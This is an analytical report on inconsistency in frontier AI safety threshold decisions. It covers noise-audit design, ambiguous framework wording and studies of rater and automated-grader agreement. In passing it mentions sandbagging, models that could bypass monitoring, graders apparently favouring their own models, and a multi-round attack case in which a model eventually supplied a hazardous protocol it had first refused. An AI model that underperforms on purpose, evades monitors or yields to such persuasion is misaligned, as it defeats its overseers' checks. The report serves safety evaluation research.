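For the release question, the assessors should all receive the same findings on capability and safeguards. Each would choose between general release, release to selected users, internal use and holding the model back, and state the highest probability of severe harm they would accept. If two assessors choose differently and accept different levels of risk, they may have different values. If they accept the same risk, expect the same benefits and still choose differently, the difference looks much more like noise.

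### Judging the same file twice

Ulery and colleagues' study is a good model for measuring occasion noise. They gave 72 fingerprint examiners 25 pairs of prints that each examiner had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

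A gap of seven months is probably too long for AI assessors, who might change their minds because they had learned about new attacks or models. After a few days, they would remember their answers. Six to eight weeks seems reasonable, and the repeated files should have new labels and a different section order. The organisers should ask afterwards who recognised a repeated file, since recognition would make occasion noise look smaller than it is.

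Auditors need to compare decisions file by file, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested AI judges on 378 pass-or-fail rulings in a simulated crisis exercise. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of a fixed rulebook's results, but the number of passes changed by only 8. A company that checked only whether two teams flagged the same number of models could miss most of their disagreements.

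Arbuzov recommends including cases with known answers to detect errors that all the assessors share. One or two files could therefore describe an early assessment of a model, made before a trial settled the question, though few such cases may exist.

### How precise the results would be

The audit's precision depends on the amount of noise, which nobody knows. Suppose the system noise in the assessors' probabilities is 20 percentage points, divided equally between level noise and pattern noise, and the files differ from one another by a similar amount. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for an audit of this size, assuming that the answers follow bell curves and the noise is similar for every file.

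| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| System noise | 20 points | 17 to 24 |
| Level noise | 14 points | 10 to 21 |
| Pattern noise | 14 points | 13 to 16 |
| Occasion noise | 10 points | 9 to 12 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.75 |

The estimate of level noise is fairly imprecise because it depends on how much 20 people differ in general strictness, whereas the estimate of pattern noise draws on all 240 first answers. The intraclass correlation is imprecise because there are only 12 files. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) repeats a recommendation to use at least 30 varied cases and three raters for that statistic. Assessing 30 files would take each assessor more than a week.

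The noise figure of 20 points is an assumption. *FUSE* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.91 among experts rating single AI outputs on one of its two tasks. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports only about 0.27 overall for the same kind of rating, and less on some questions. If the correlation for whole case files were between 0.27 and 0.91, the noise would be between about 6 and 33 points. The intervals for noise would widen or narrow roughly in proportion, so even at 33 points the audit could distinguish a serious problem from a minor one.

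Results for individual files would be much less precise. If 7 of the 20 assessors said that a model had crossed the threshold, the share in a larger pool of similar people could be anywhere from 18% to 57%. The average rate at which pairs of assessors disagree on the eight borderline files would be accurate to within roughly eight percentage points. The audit would also be poor at comparing insiders with outsiders, because a gap of less than about 14 percentage points between their average probabilities could easily be due to chance.

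### Obstacles

Assessors will recognise some of the models. A file describing a model that scored 100% on ExploitBench and broke out of a hardened browser is obviously about Astra, and anyone in the field knows what OpenAI decided. The editors can't remove those results without removing the reasons for the verdict. Unreleased versions are harder to recognise, at least for outsiders. The organisers could also combine results from several models into one fictional model, though experts would have to check that the combination is plausible. After the last file, the assessors should say which models they recognised, so that the analysts can repeat the calculations without those answers.

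Much of the evidence is secret, and some of it would be dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) that authors publish what they safely can and show hazardous material to a confidential panel. Authors who can't show it even to the panel should not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold. In a noise audit, the assessors could similarly read the files in a secure room, and the company could publish only the anonymous grid of answers, which contains nothing hazardous.

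Readers would then have to trust that the company hadn't filled the audit with easy cases. An outside organisation could choose the files instead, but it would need much more access than outsiders usually get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors with deep, secure access to companies' non-public information, and such auditors could run a noise audit. The outside assessors would need the same files as the insiders, or the audit would partly measure differences in access.

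Finding 20 qualified people may be difficult, especially in biology, and an expert on viruses can't replace an expert on software flaws. With eight assessors instead of 20, the interval for a system noise of 20 points would widen from 17–24 to about 15–28, which would still be informative.

The hardest obstacle is that groups normally reach the verdicts, and a group's noise differs from that of its individual members. Discussion may cancel out individual errors, or one confident member may sway everyone else. There is some evidence that simple averaging describes group verdicts reasonably well. Arbuzov modelled each NeurIPS committee as averaging its reviewers' scores and applying a cut-off. Given the measured correlation between the two committees' scores in 2014, the model predicts that one committee would reject 48.1% of the papers the other accepted, and the actual figure was 49.5%. Arbuzov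 regards this as a weak test, because the uncertainty in the correlation would allow any prediction from 44% to 52%. Conference reviewers also have much less time to persuade one another than a company's safety committee does.

After giving their individual answers, the 20 assessors could form four groups of five, discuss the files and reach group verdicts. With only four groups, the measured rate of disagreement could easily be wrong by 25 percentage points. The alternative is to copy the NeurIPS experiment with real decisions. For each new model, the company would appoint two separate groups, and each would record its verdict before learning the other's. This would avoid the problems of recognisable models and artificial cases, but the evidence would accumulate slowly. If the groups disagreed on two of the first ten models, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

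## What the published frameworks leave to judgement

Even without a noise audit, the wording of a developer's published framework shows where noise could enter a decision. If a rule has two reasonable readings, two careful assessors can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. The wording does not show how much noise there is, because colleagues who have worked together for years may share an unwritten understanding of a vague rule and apply it consistently, and assessors applying a precise rule may still disagree when the test results are ambiguous.

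### The wording of the thresholds

The version of Anthropic's policy in force in early December 2026 dates from July 2026, OpenAI's framework from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April 2026. The table paraphrases one biological and one cyber threshold from each of these companies, and from Microsoft and Amazon. Quotation marks show company wording that two careful readers could apply differently.

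| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential" for catastrophic damage | None in this policy |
| OpenAI (High) | Gives novices "meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Removes "existing bottlenecks" to larger operations, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets |
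| Google DeepMind | Can "significantly assist" a "low-resourced" actor, with a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties | Gives "sufficient uplift" with "high impact" attacks to add expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Microsoft (High) | Gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert developing a novel threat, or to a "medium-skilled" person developing a known one | Gives "meaningful uplift" to a "low-to-medium skilled" person carrying out "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks |
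| Amazon | Gives "material uplift" that would enable a non-expert to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon | Gives "material uplift" that would enable a "moderately skilled" person to find "high-value" flaws and automate attacks on them |

The wording for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon comes from two industry summaries by the Frontier Model Forum. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists biological thresholds as of May 2025, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Google DeepMind has revised its framework since both dates, so its current wording may differ.

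Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability compared with other available tools. Suppose a trial finds that 5 out of 100 beginners complete a hazardous laboratory task using only the internet, and 16 out of 100 complete it with a model's help. One assessor calls the uplift significant because the success rate more than tripled. Another disagrees because 84 of the people who had the model still failed. A third calls it significant in the statistical sense, because a useless model would produce a gap this large only once or twice in 100 trials.

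The three assessors agree on every fact. Now suppose that five assessors each require a different number of extra successes before calling the uplift significant: 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20. The trial found 11, so three of them say that the model has crossed the threshold and two say that it hasn't. In a large group with the same split, 48% of pairs would disagree. Leaving "significant" undefined can therefore produce about as much disagreement as there was on the biased and noisy panel in the earlier example, whose members disagreed about how many beginners would succeed.

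The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, wrote in 2025 that because "significant" is ambiguous, developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable or calls for further action. It added that this subjectivity could make it harder to set benchmarks that are consistent and comparable between companies. Nine months later, it made almost exactly the same statement about cyber thresholds and still listed the meaning of "significantly enable" as an open question. Companies benefit from flexible rules, so their own association's admission that flexibility has drawbacks is fairly persuasive.

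Besides interpreting the adjectives for uplift, assessors have to imagine the person who receives the help. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which covers both biologists and programmers. Biology graduates might gain little from a model because they already know the techniques, or gain a lot because only they can follow its instructions. An assessor who imagines a programmer is estimating the uplift for someone with different knowledge.

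For cyberattacks, the strength of the target matters as much as the attacker's skill. "Reasonably hardened" could describe a company that installs its software updates promptly or one with a full-time security team. Meta's first cyber threshold is easier to apply because it refers to a corporate network protected by measures such as up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum found little consensus on what counts as best practice in security.

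The Frontier Model Forum classifies Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold. But an assessor who applied the threshold's January wording literally would have to estimate expected harm, which depends on how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Capability thresholds were meant to avoid such risk estimates.

Adjacent levels can also overlap. A model reaches Microsoft's High level if it gives meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled person planning a highly destructive attack. It reaches the Critical level if it gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person trying to find and exploit major vulnerabilities. A model that helps a beginner find a major vulnerability and use it to attack a power grid seems to fit both descriptions. Microsoft's assessors presumably have some way to tell the levels apart, but a newcomer couldn't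 infer it from these two definitions.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's published results for Astra included successful attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. A strict reader might want a longer list, while another might think these two targets are so difficult that easier ones need no separate test.

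### How Anthropic's rules became more and less precise

Anthropic's revisions show that a policy can become more precise in one part and less precise in another. In May 2025, the instructions for its main biological threshold required assessors to compare what attackers could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. Assessors had to assume that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

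Anthropic's current threshold for known kinds of weapon doesn't specify a baseline, budget or time limit, so assessors now have to choose these themselves or follow some convention outside the policy. An assessor who assumes attackers have a month will find much less danger than one who assumes they have a year.

The threshold for novel weapons has become more specific. A model now meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, "small number" means something like hundreds, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the harm should be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. These details make assessors more likely to have the same kind of specialist in mind, though they can still disagree about whether the model is as good as that specialist.

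Anthropic's rules on evidence have moved away from numbers. In October 2024 the company stopped tying its verdicts to tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the thresholds. It also dropped a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation (testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability) and another that required a sixfold safety margin between the tested model and the danger level. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

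The numerical limits in Anthropic's earlier policy made mistakes visible. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had not explicitly designed its tests in one area around the sixfold margin. A reviewer of the current policy has to decide whether an argument is "strong", and nobody can measure numerically how far an argument falls short of that standard.

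However, the sixfold margin was less exact than it looked. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't predict such margins with confidence using its methods, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Assessors would have agreed on the number in the rule without knowing whether a particular model satisfied it.

The consequences of a verdict have also become less automatic. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Two assessors who agree that a model has crossed a threshold may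 therefore still disagree about what should happen next.

### Evidence, decision-makers and doubtful cases

The three main frameworks have similar procedures. Staff collect several kinds of evidence, senior people judge it, and the rules give them some options if the answer is unclear.

| Developer | Evidence | Who decides | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests of capability and behaviour, plus any other relevant evidence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No general rule; the officer makes "judgment calls" on what the policy means |
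| OpenAI | Automated tests with indicator scores set in advance, plus deeper studies | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The group can ask for more study |
| Google DeepMind | "Early warning" tests, expert assessments and other information | An internal "governance function", at least for small early releases | An alert level below the threshold prompts a closer assessment |

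None of these procedures includes a formula for combining the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum considers this unavoidable for now, because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold and it isn't clear which combination of tests would. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

How noise would appear also depends on who decides. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and approves decisions under it. Verdicts may be more consistent across models because one person can apply the same interpretation each time. But a different officer might interpret the policy differently, and with only one officer in the post, nobody would see the difference. At OpenAI, leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation, so an audit of the group alone would miss any noise the leaders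 add.

Google DeepMind's alert levels are probably the best of the three rules for doubtful cases. They are meant to give warning before a model reaches the threshold, and may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches an alert level, the company assesses how close it is to posing a real danger and plans a response. If the assessors conclude that the model is still far from the threshold and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert level. One team might therefore add safeguards after an alert, while another might decide that the alert level was too sensitive.

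OpenAI's framework addresses the doubt that arises when a model can deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. It suggests finding a test method that overcomes this or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. The estimate helps only if assessors agree on how much ability the model may be hiding. OpenAI's statement in August that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra reflects a more common kind of doubt, in which the evidence is alarming but incomplete.

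Some judgements come before the formal assessment. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. A later version needs another assessment only if it has "meaningful" new capabilities or "material" improvements that the company believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. If one team orders a new assessment and another doesn't, they may reach different verdicts without disagreeing about the threshold. An audit that begins with finished case files would not detect this.

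The frameworks also leave decisions about safeguards to judgement. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against theft for a model that has reached a misuse threshold, but the company can also accept the risk if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

All three frameworks consider what rivals are doing. Google DeepMind may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes its lead is "significant".

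These rules have a reasonable purpose, since holding back a model does little good if the same danger is freely available elsewhere. They also require assessors to judge models they cannot fully inspect. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply and will have to use its best judgement. Two assessors who agree about their own company's model could still reach different release decisions because one thinks a competitor is three months behind and the other thinks nine.

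### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much twelve companies commit to do in their safety frameworks. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion and published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each score.

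Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for a policy that the company completely rewrote two months later, so it may not apply to the current one.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
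|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The last row matters most for threshold verdicts, because it covers how companies define the risk they will accept and turn it into measurable limits. Even a framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would earn little more than a quarter of the marks in that row, so a company that wanted clearer limits would have to invent much of the wording itself. In governance, by contrast, most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

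Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also left themselves discretion over major steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto a release. Only Anthropic described a role similar to an executive risk officer. At the seven companies that scored zero on internal audit, nobody would be routinely responsible for noticing that two teams had applied the same rule differently.

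A low score doesn't prove that a company's verdicts are noisy. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they note that a company may do more or less than it writes. They also list subjective judgement in the scoring as a limitation of their study. Their 780 scores would suit a small noise audit. A second team could score the same documents without seeing the first team's results, and analysts could calculate the agreement on each criterion.

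The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also grades AI companies, but its AI Safety Index covers more than their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe the index as a comprehensive evaluation with 33 indicators, whereas their own study examines only frameworks, in more depth. A company with a weak framework and good practices elsewhere could rank higher in the index than in the study even if both sets of scorers read its framework the same way, so a difference between the two rankings is poor evidence of noise.

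The two assessments agree more on the thresholds themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes OpenAI's indicators as mainly qualitative and finds no clear link between them and particular tests or scores. It makes one exception for the Critical threshold for AI that improves AI, which has a more quantitative baseline. OpenAI would consider that threshold met if, for several months, a generation of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Because the institute's reviewers used the same concepts of risk and control indicators as Stelling and colleagues, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had developed their standards separately.

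### What developers must write down by law

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but two legal systems now require large developers to have one. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it applies in full to developers that use extremely large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must create, implement and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a transparency report for each model they release.

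Anthropic, which supported the law, says the transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the steps it took to follow its framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They can face financial penalties for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation, but say it is legally unclear what counts as one.

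The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which commits it to giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. A developer using it would have to describe how it identifies and analyses risks, how it decides whether to accept them, when it expects to reach higher risk levels, and how well its safeguards work.

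These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its rules quietly, but they don't make the rules precise. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises SB 53 for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. The fines may even discourage precision, because a company that promises to pause at a particular score has plainly broken its word if it carries on, while one that promises to act "as appropriate" can nearly always defend what it did. Regulators could reduce this incentive by asking for measurable commitments as well as honest compliance.

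Legal duties have also led some companies to keep more than one framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold. The voluntary policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than a statutory definition. An assessor who judges a model's risk catastrophic under one document may therefore still have to decide whether it is catastrophic under the other.

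### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The framework's wording on High cyber capability can by itself lead to such a dispute.

For a model at that level, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acts against its developers' intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". According to the framework, a model that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring and other restrictions might undermine the company's control over every other risk if it also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like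 a cyberattack.

Read strictly, the requirement means that every model with High cyber capability needs the misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, because the list of requirements contains no further condition. On a narrower reading, the safeguards address the danger in the neighbouring column, so a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them. The narrower reading is further from the wording but better explains why the requirement exists.

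Another table in the framework doesn't resolve the question. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical capability in any main risk area. This could apply to all such models or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. The column heading is "Potential response", so the report may not even be compulsory.

Under the narrower reading, assessors must also determine whether the model has long-range autonomy, which is difficult. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy among the abilities that either need more research before they can be measured rigorously or don't directly cause severe harm. The answer may depend on why the model reached the High level. A model that can automate a whole cyberattack already comes close to the definition of long-range autonomy, but one that is only very good at finding and exploiting software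 flaws may not.

The misalignment safeguards in the cyber row apply only once a model is in large-scale "internal" use, so releasing it to the public would not by itself trigger them. Outsiders can rarely observe use inside a company, and the row doesn't define "large-scale".

The dispute is better evidence of ambiguity than of noise, because OpenAI knew more about the model than its critics did and had a strong interest in the answer. A fairer, inexpensive test would be to give 20 lawyers and risk managers the relevant tables and a description of an imaginary model with High cyber capability, wide internal use and no long-range autonomy, and ask each of them separately whether it needs misalignment safeguards. If they disagreed, OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by adding one clause to the requirement, although its assessors would still need a way to tell whether a real model has long-range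 autonomy.

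## How far raters agree on the same AI output

Several research groups have tested how consistently people apply a written standard to AI outputs. They give raters the same answers or conversations and the same scoring guide, called a rubric, and compare the scores. These studies meet the main condition for measuring noise because every rater answers the same question from the same evidence. But they test judgments of single outputs, not the judgment of a whole model that a threshold determination requires.

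### Three experts on chemical and biological safety

The highest agreement comes from *FUSE*, a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities that researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications tested on twelve commercial models. In its defence task, an automated attacker spends five rounds trying to persuade a model to give hazardous help. In one case, the attacker posed as an emergency team planning a drill. The model refused in the first round but had supplied a complete technical protocol by the fifth. In the harm task, a model answers a single hazardous question and is scored on how usable the answer is. Both scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a safer model in the defence task and a more dangerous answer in the harm task.

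Three experts separately scored 50 defence conversations and 50 harm answers, without knowing which model had produced them. They also rated each conversation and answer on a three-level scale from safe to unsafe.

| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation of the experts' scores | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Kappa of the experts' verdicts | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Each expert's average score | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
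| Automated grader's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |

The experts agreed less on verdicts than on scores, which can happen even when raters draw the line in the same place. Suppose two raters' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.91. If both call everything above the midpoint unsafe, they will still reach opposite verdicts on about 13% of items, and kappa will be about 0.73. A correlation of 0.85 gives a kappa of about 0.65. The comparison is rough because the real verdicts had three levels, but it suggests that turning scores into verdicts explains most of the drop in agreement.

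One expert gave the lowest average score in both tasks. The researchers call this expert consistently stricter, but a low score is a strict safety judgement only in the defence task, where it means that the model gave in too easily. In the harm task, it means that the answer wasn't very dangerous. The expert scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale, so the low marks may reflect a scoring habit rather than a view about danger. When the researchers stretched this expert's harm scores to cover the full scale, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

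The experts agreed least on innovation, the part of the harm score that measures how far an answer goes beyond publicly documented information. They ranked the answers similarly, but their average scores were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25. Innovation is the part of the score closest to uplift, on which most biological thresholds depend.

### Same ranking, different verdicts

The researchers used the experts mainly to check an automated grader. This was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which graded all the defence conversations and harm answers. It ranked the sample much as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But its scores averaged 24 points higher than theirs for defence, which made the models look safer than the experts thought, and 18 points higher for harm, which made them look more dangerous.

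A grader can rank every output in the same order as the experts and still reach very different verdicts. The table shows five hypothetical answers scored by experts and by a grader that always scores 18 points higher. A company flags any answer that scores 50 or more for harm.

| Answer | Experts | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 43 |
| B | 35 | 53 |
| C | 40 | 58 |
| D | 45 | 63 |
| E | 60 | 78 |
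| Flagged | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The rank correlation is 1, but the grader flags four times as many answers. A company could safely use this grader to tell which of two models is worse, but not to decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

Subtracting 18 from the grader's scores would solve the problem in this example but not in *FUSE*, where the gap between grader and experts depended on how dangerous the output was. The grader's score was typically 32 points too high for harm answers that most of the experts considered safe, but only 2 points too high for unsafe ones. Subtracting 18 from every score would therefore leave a typical unsafe answer 16 points too low. In the defence task, the gap grew from about 4 points for safe conversations to 46 for unsafe ones, so subtracting the average of 24 would still make the unsafe conversations look 22 points too safe.

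The researchers also tried a more flexible correction, a curve fitted to the experts' harm scores. It lowered the twelve models' average harm scores from a range of 69 to 78 to a range of 52 to 56, and kept the models in nearly the same order. Under a rule that models must score below 60, all twelve would have failed before the correction and passed after it.

### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found far less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four AI models had given to invented users with problems ranging from attention disorders to suicidal thoughts. After practising together with the rubric for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately rated eight qualities of each answer on five-point scales. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 for active listening to 0.09 for boundaries (how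 clearly the model stated its own limits and advised professional help).

Suicide and self-harm were among the subjects raters disagreed on most. Ratings of answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three ratings, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention disorders. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but in the paper's figures it was very slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and attention disorders is probably real, though it is small compared with the disagreement on every subject.

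Disagreement about boundaries was systematic. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries. Of the 170 answers that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2. In interviews, C explained that a high mark required the model to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

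Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held incompatible views of good care, which more training or discussion could not reconcile. The interviews support this, but the rubric was also ambiguous. Its description of a 2 starts with "No disclaimer" and then lists overstepping into diagnosis, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care. An answer that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI meets half of each description. One more sentence in the rubric would have settled how to score such an answer, even if A or C disagreed with the rule.

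Rater C may also have been less uniformly strict than the paper suggests. C's scores for the severity and likelihood of harm averaged 4.7 and 4.8, the highest of the three raters, and the researchers interpret this as concern about harm. But in their printed rubric, a 5 on either scale means no foreseeable harm. If the raters followed the rubric, C was the least concerned of the three about harm but the strictest about boundaries. That would be pattern noise, which adding half a point to all of C's ratings would not correct.

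Agreement was also low in a study with more raters. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) describes simulated AI counselling sessions in Japanese, each rated by eight to ten experts. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth.

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between the two expert panels comes from the range of cases, since the intraclass correlation falls when cases are alike. The psychiatrists' average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, so they saw few answers that everyone could agree were terrible. A rough calculation from the published averages shows the size of this effect. On a 100-point scale, the psychiatrists' noise was about 20 points, while the answers had a standard deviation of only about 12. The defence conversations in *FUSE* must have had a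 standard deviation of at least 21 points. If it was between 21 and 30, the noise among those experts was about 7 to 9 points. With cases that varied as much, the psychiatrists' intraclass correlation would have been about 0.5 to 0.7 instead of 0.27. The range of cases therefore explains much of the gap, but the psychiatrists were also at least twice as noisy as the defence experts.

Raters can agree even when the subject is suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The clinicians rated five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it recognised the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating about 75% of the time.

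These clinicians trained together, received feedback after every 30 conversations and filled in a form with 30 specific items. The form also settled the question that had divided A and C by assigning the middle rating, "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", to a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI. Clinicians who consider this too harsh or too lenient can still apply it consistently, because the rubric's writers have already made the value judgement. An AI company could likewise define a word like "significant" in its thresholds, and its assessors would probably agree more often even if the definition was poor.

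All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, so shared habits may explain some of their agreement. The same might be true of raters at an AI company.

Even with the detailed form, some disagreements were extreme. In 27.5% of the pairs that disagreed, one clinician chose the best rating and the other chose "High Potential for Harm". The rubric may be partly responsible, because the most severe item that a clinician ticks determines the whole rating. If only one of two clinicians notices a missing crisis line, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

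A cybersecurity example also suggests that stricter rubrics improve agreement. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement among three security experts was between 0.22 and 0.41 in the first round of one scoring task. Agreement rose to between 0.53 and 0.65 after they relabelled the material using stricter descriptions of each score, though some of the increase may have come from seeing the material again. Values later reached 0.93 to 0.97, but the paper treats those only as signs that the experts had converged and relies instead on a fourth expert's independent check of all 200 entries.

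Values probably matter too, because the panels answered different kinds of question. Chemists with different politics could agree on whether a set of instructions is complete enough to follow, since that is mostly a technical question. But a rater's view on whether a chatbot should keep a distressed person talking or send them straight to a doctor depends partly on which failure the rater thinks is worse. Release decisions depend more on values, so agreement on technical questions may be a poor guide to how consistently a company makes them.

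### Changing the automated grader

Developers test models on far more outputs than people can read, so automated graders do much of the scoring. These graders score consistently. When Bentley and colleagues ran each of four graders five times on the same conversations, alpha between a grader's own runs was 0.92 to 0.98. The graders also agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, with alphas of 0.77 to 0.82. But they missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus had put at high potential for harm.

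A grader that gives almost the same results each time has very little occasion noise, but a different grader may still give different results. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) studied this at Microsoft by measuring how often AI models avoided deception in conversation. They counted a statement as deceptive if it was materially misleading about facts, sources or the model's own actions, whatever the model's intention. A simulated user held 120 conversations with each of three models, and the same three models then each graded all the transcripts. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each grader judged free of deception.

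| Grader | Testing GPT-5.5 | Testing Opus 4.7 | Testing Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

If a company required 90%, all three models would pass with Grok 4.3 as the grader, only Opus 4.7 would pass with Opus 4.7 as the grader, and none would pass with GPT-5.5. The ranking also depends on the grader. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked themselves first, which looks like favouritism, though Grok 4.3 did not. *FUSE* found that GPT-4o-mini also graded its own family differently, but more harshly. It gave answers from OpenAI's models harm scores about 8 points higher than other graders did, compared with 1 to 3 points higher for other companies' models, where a higher score is worse.

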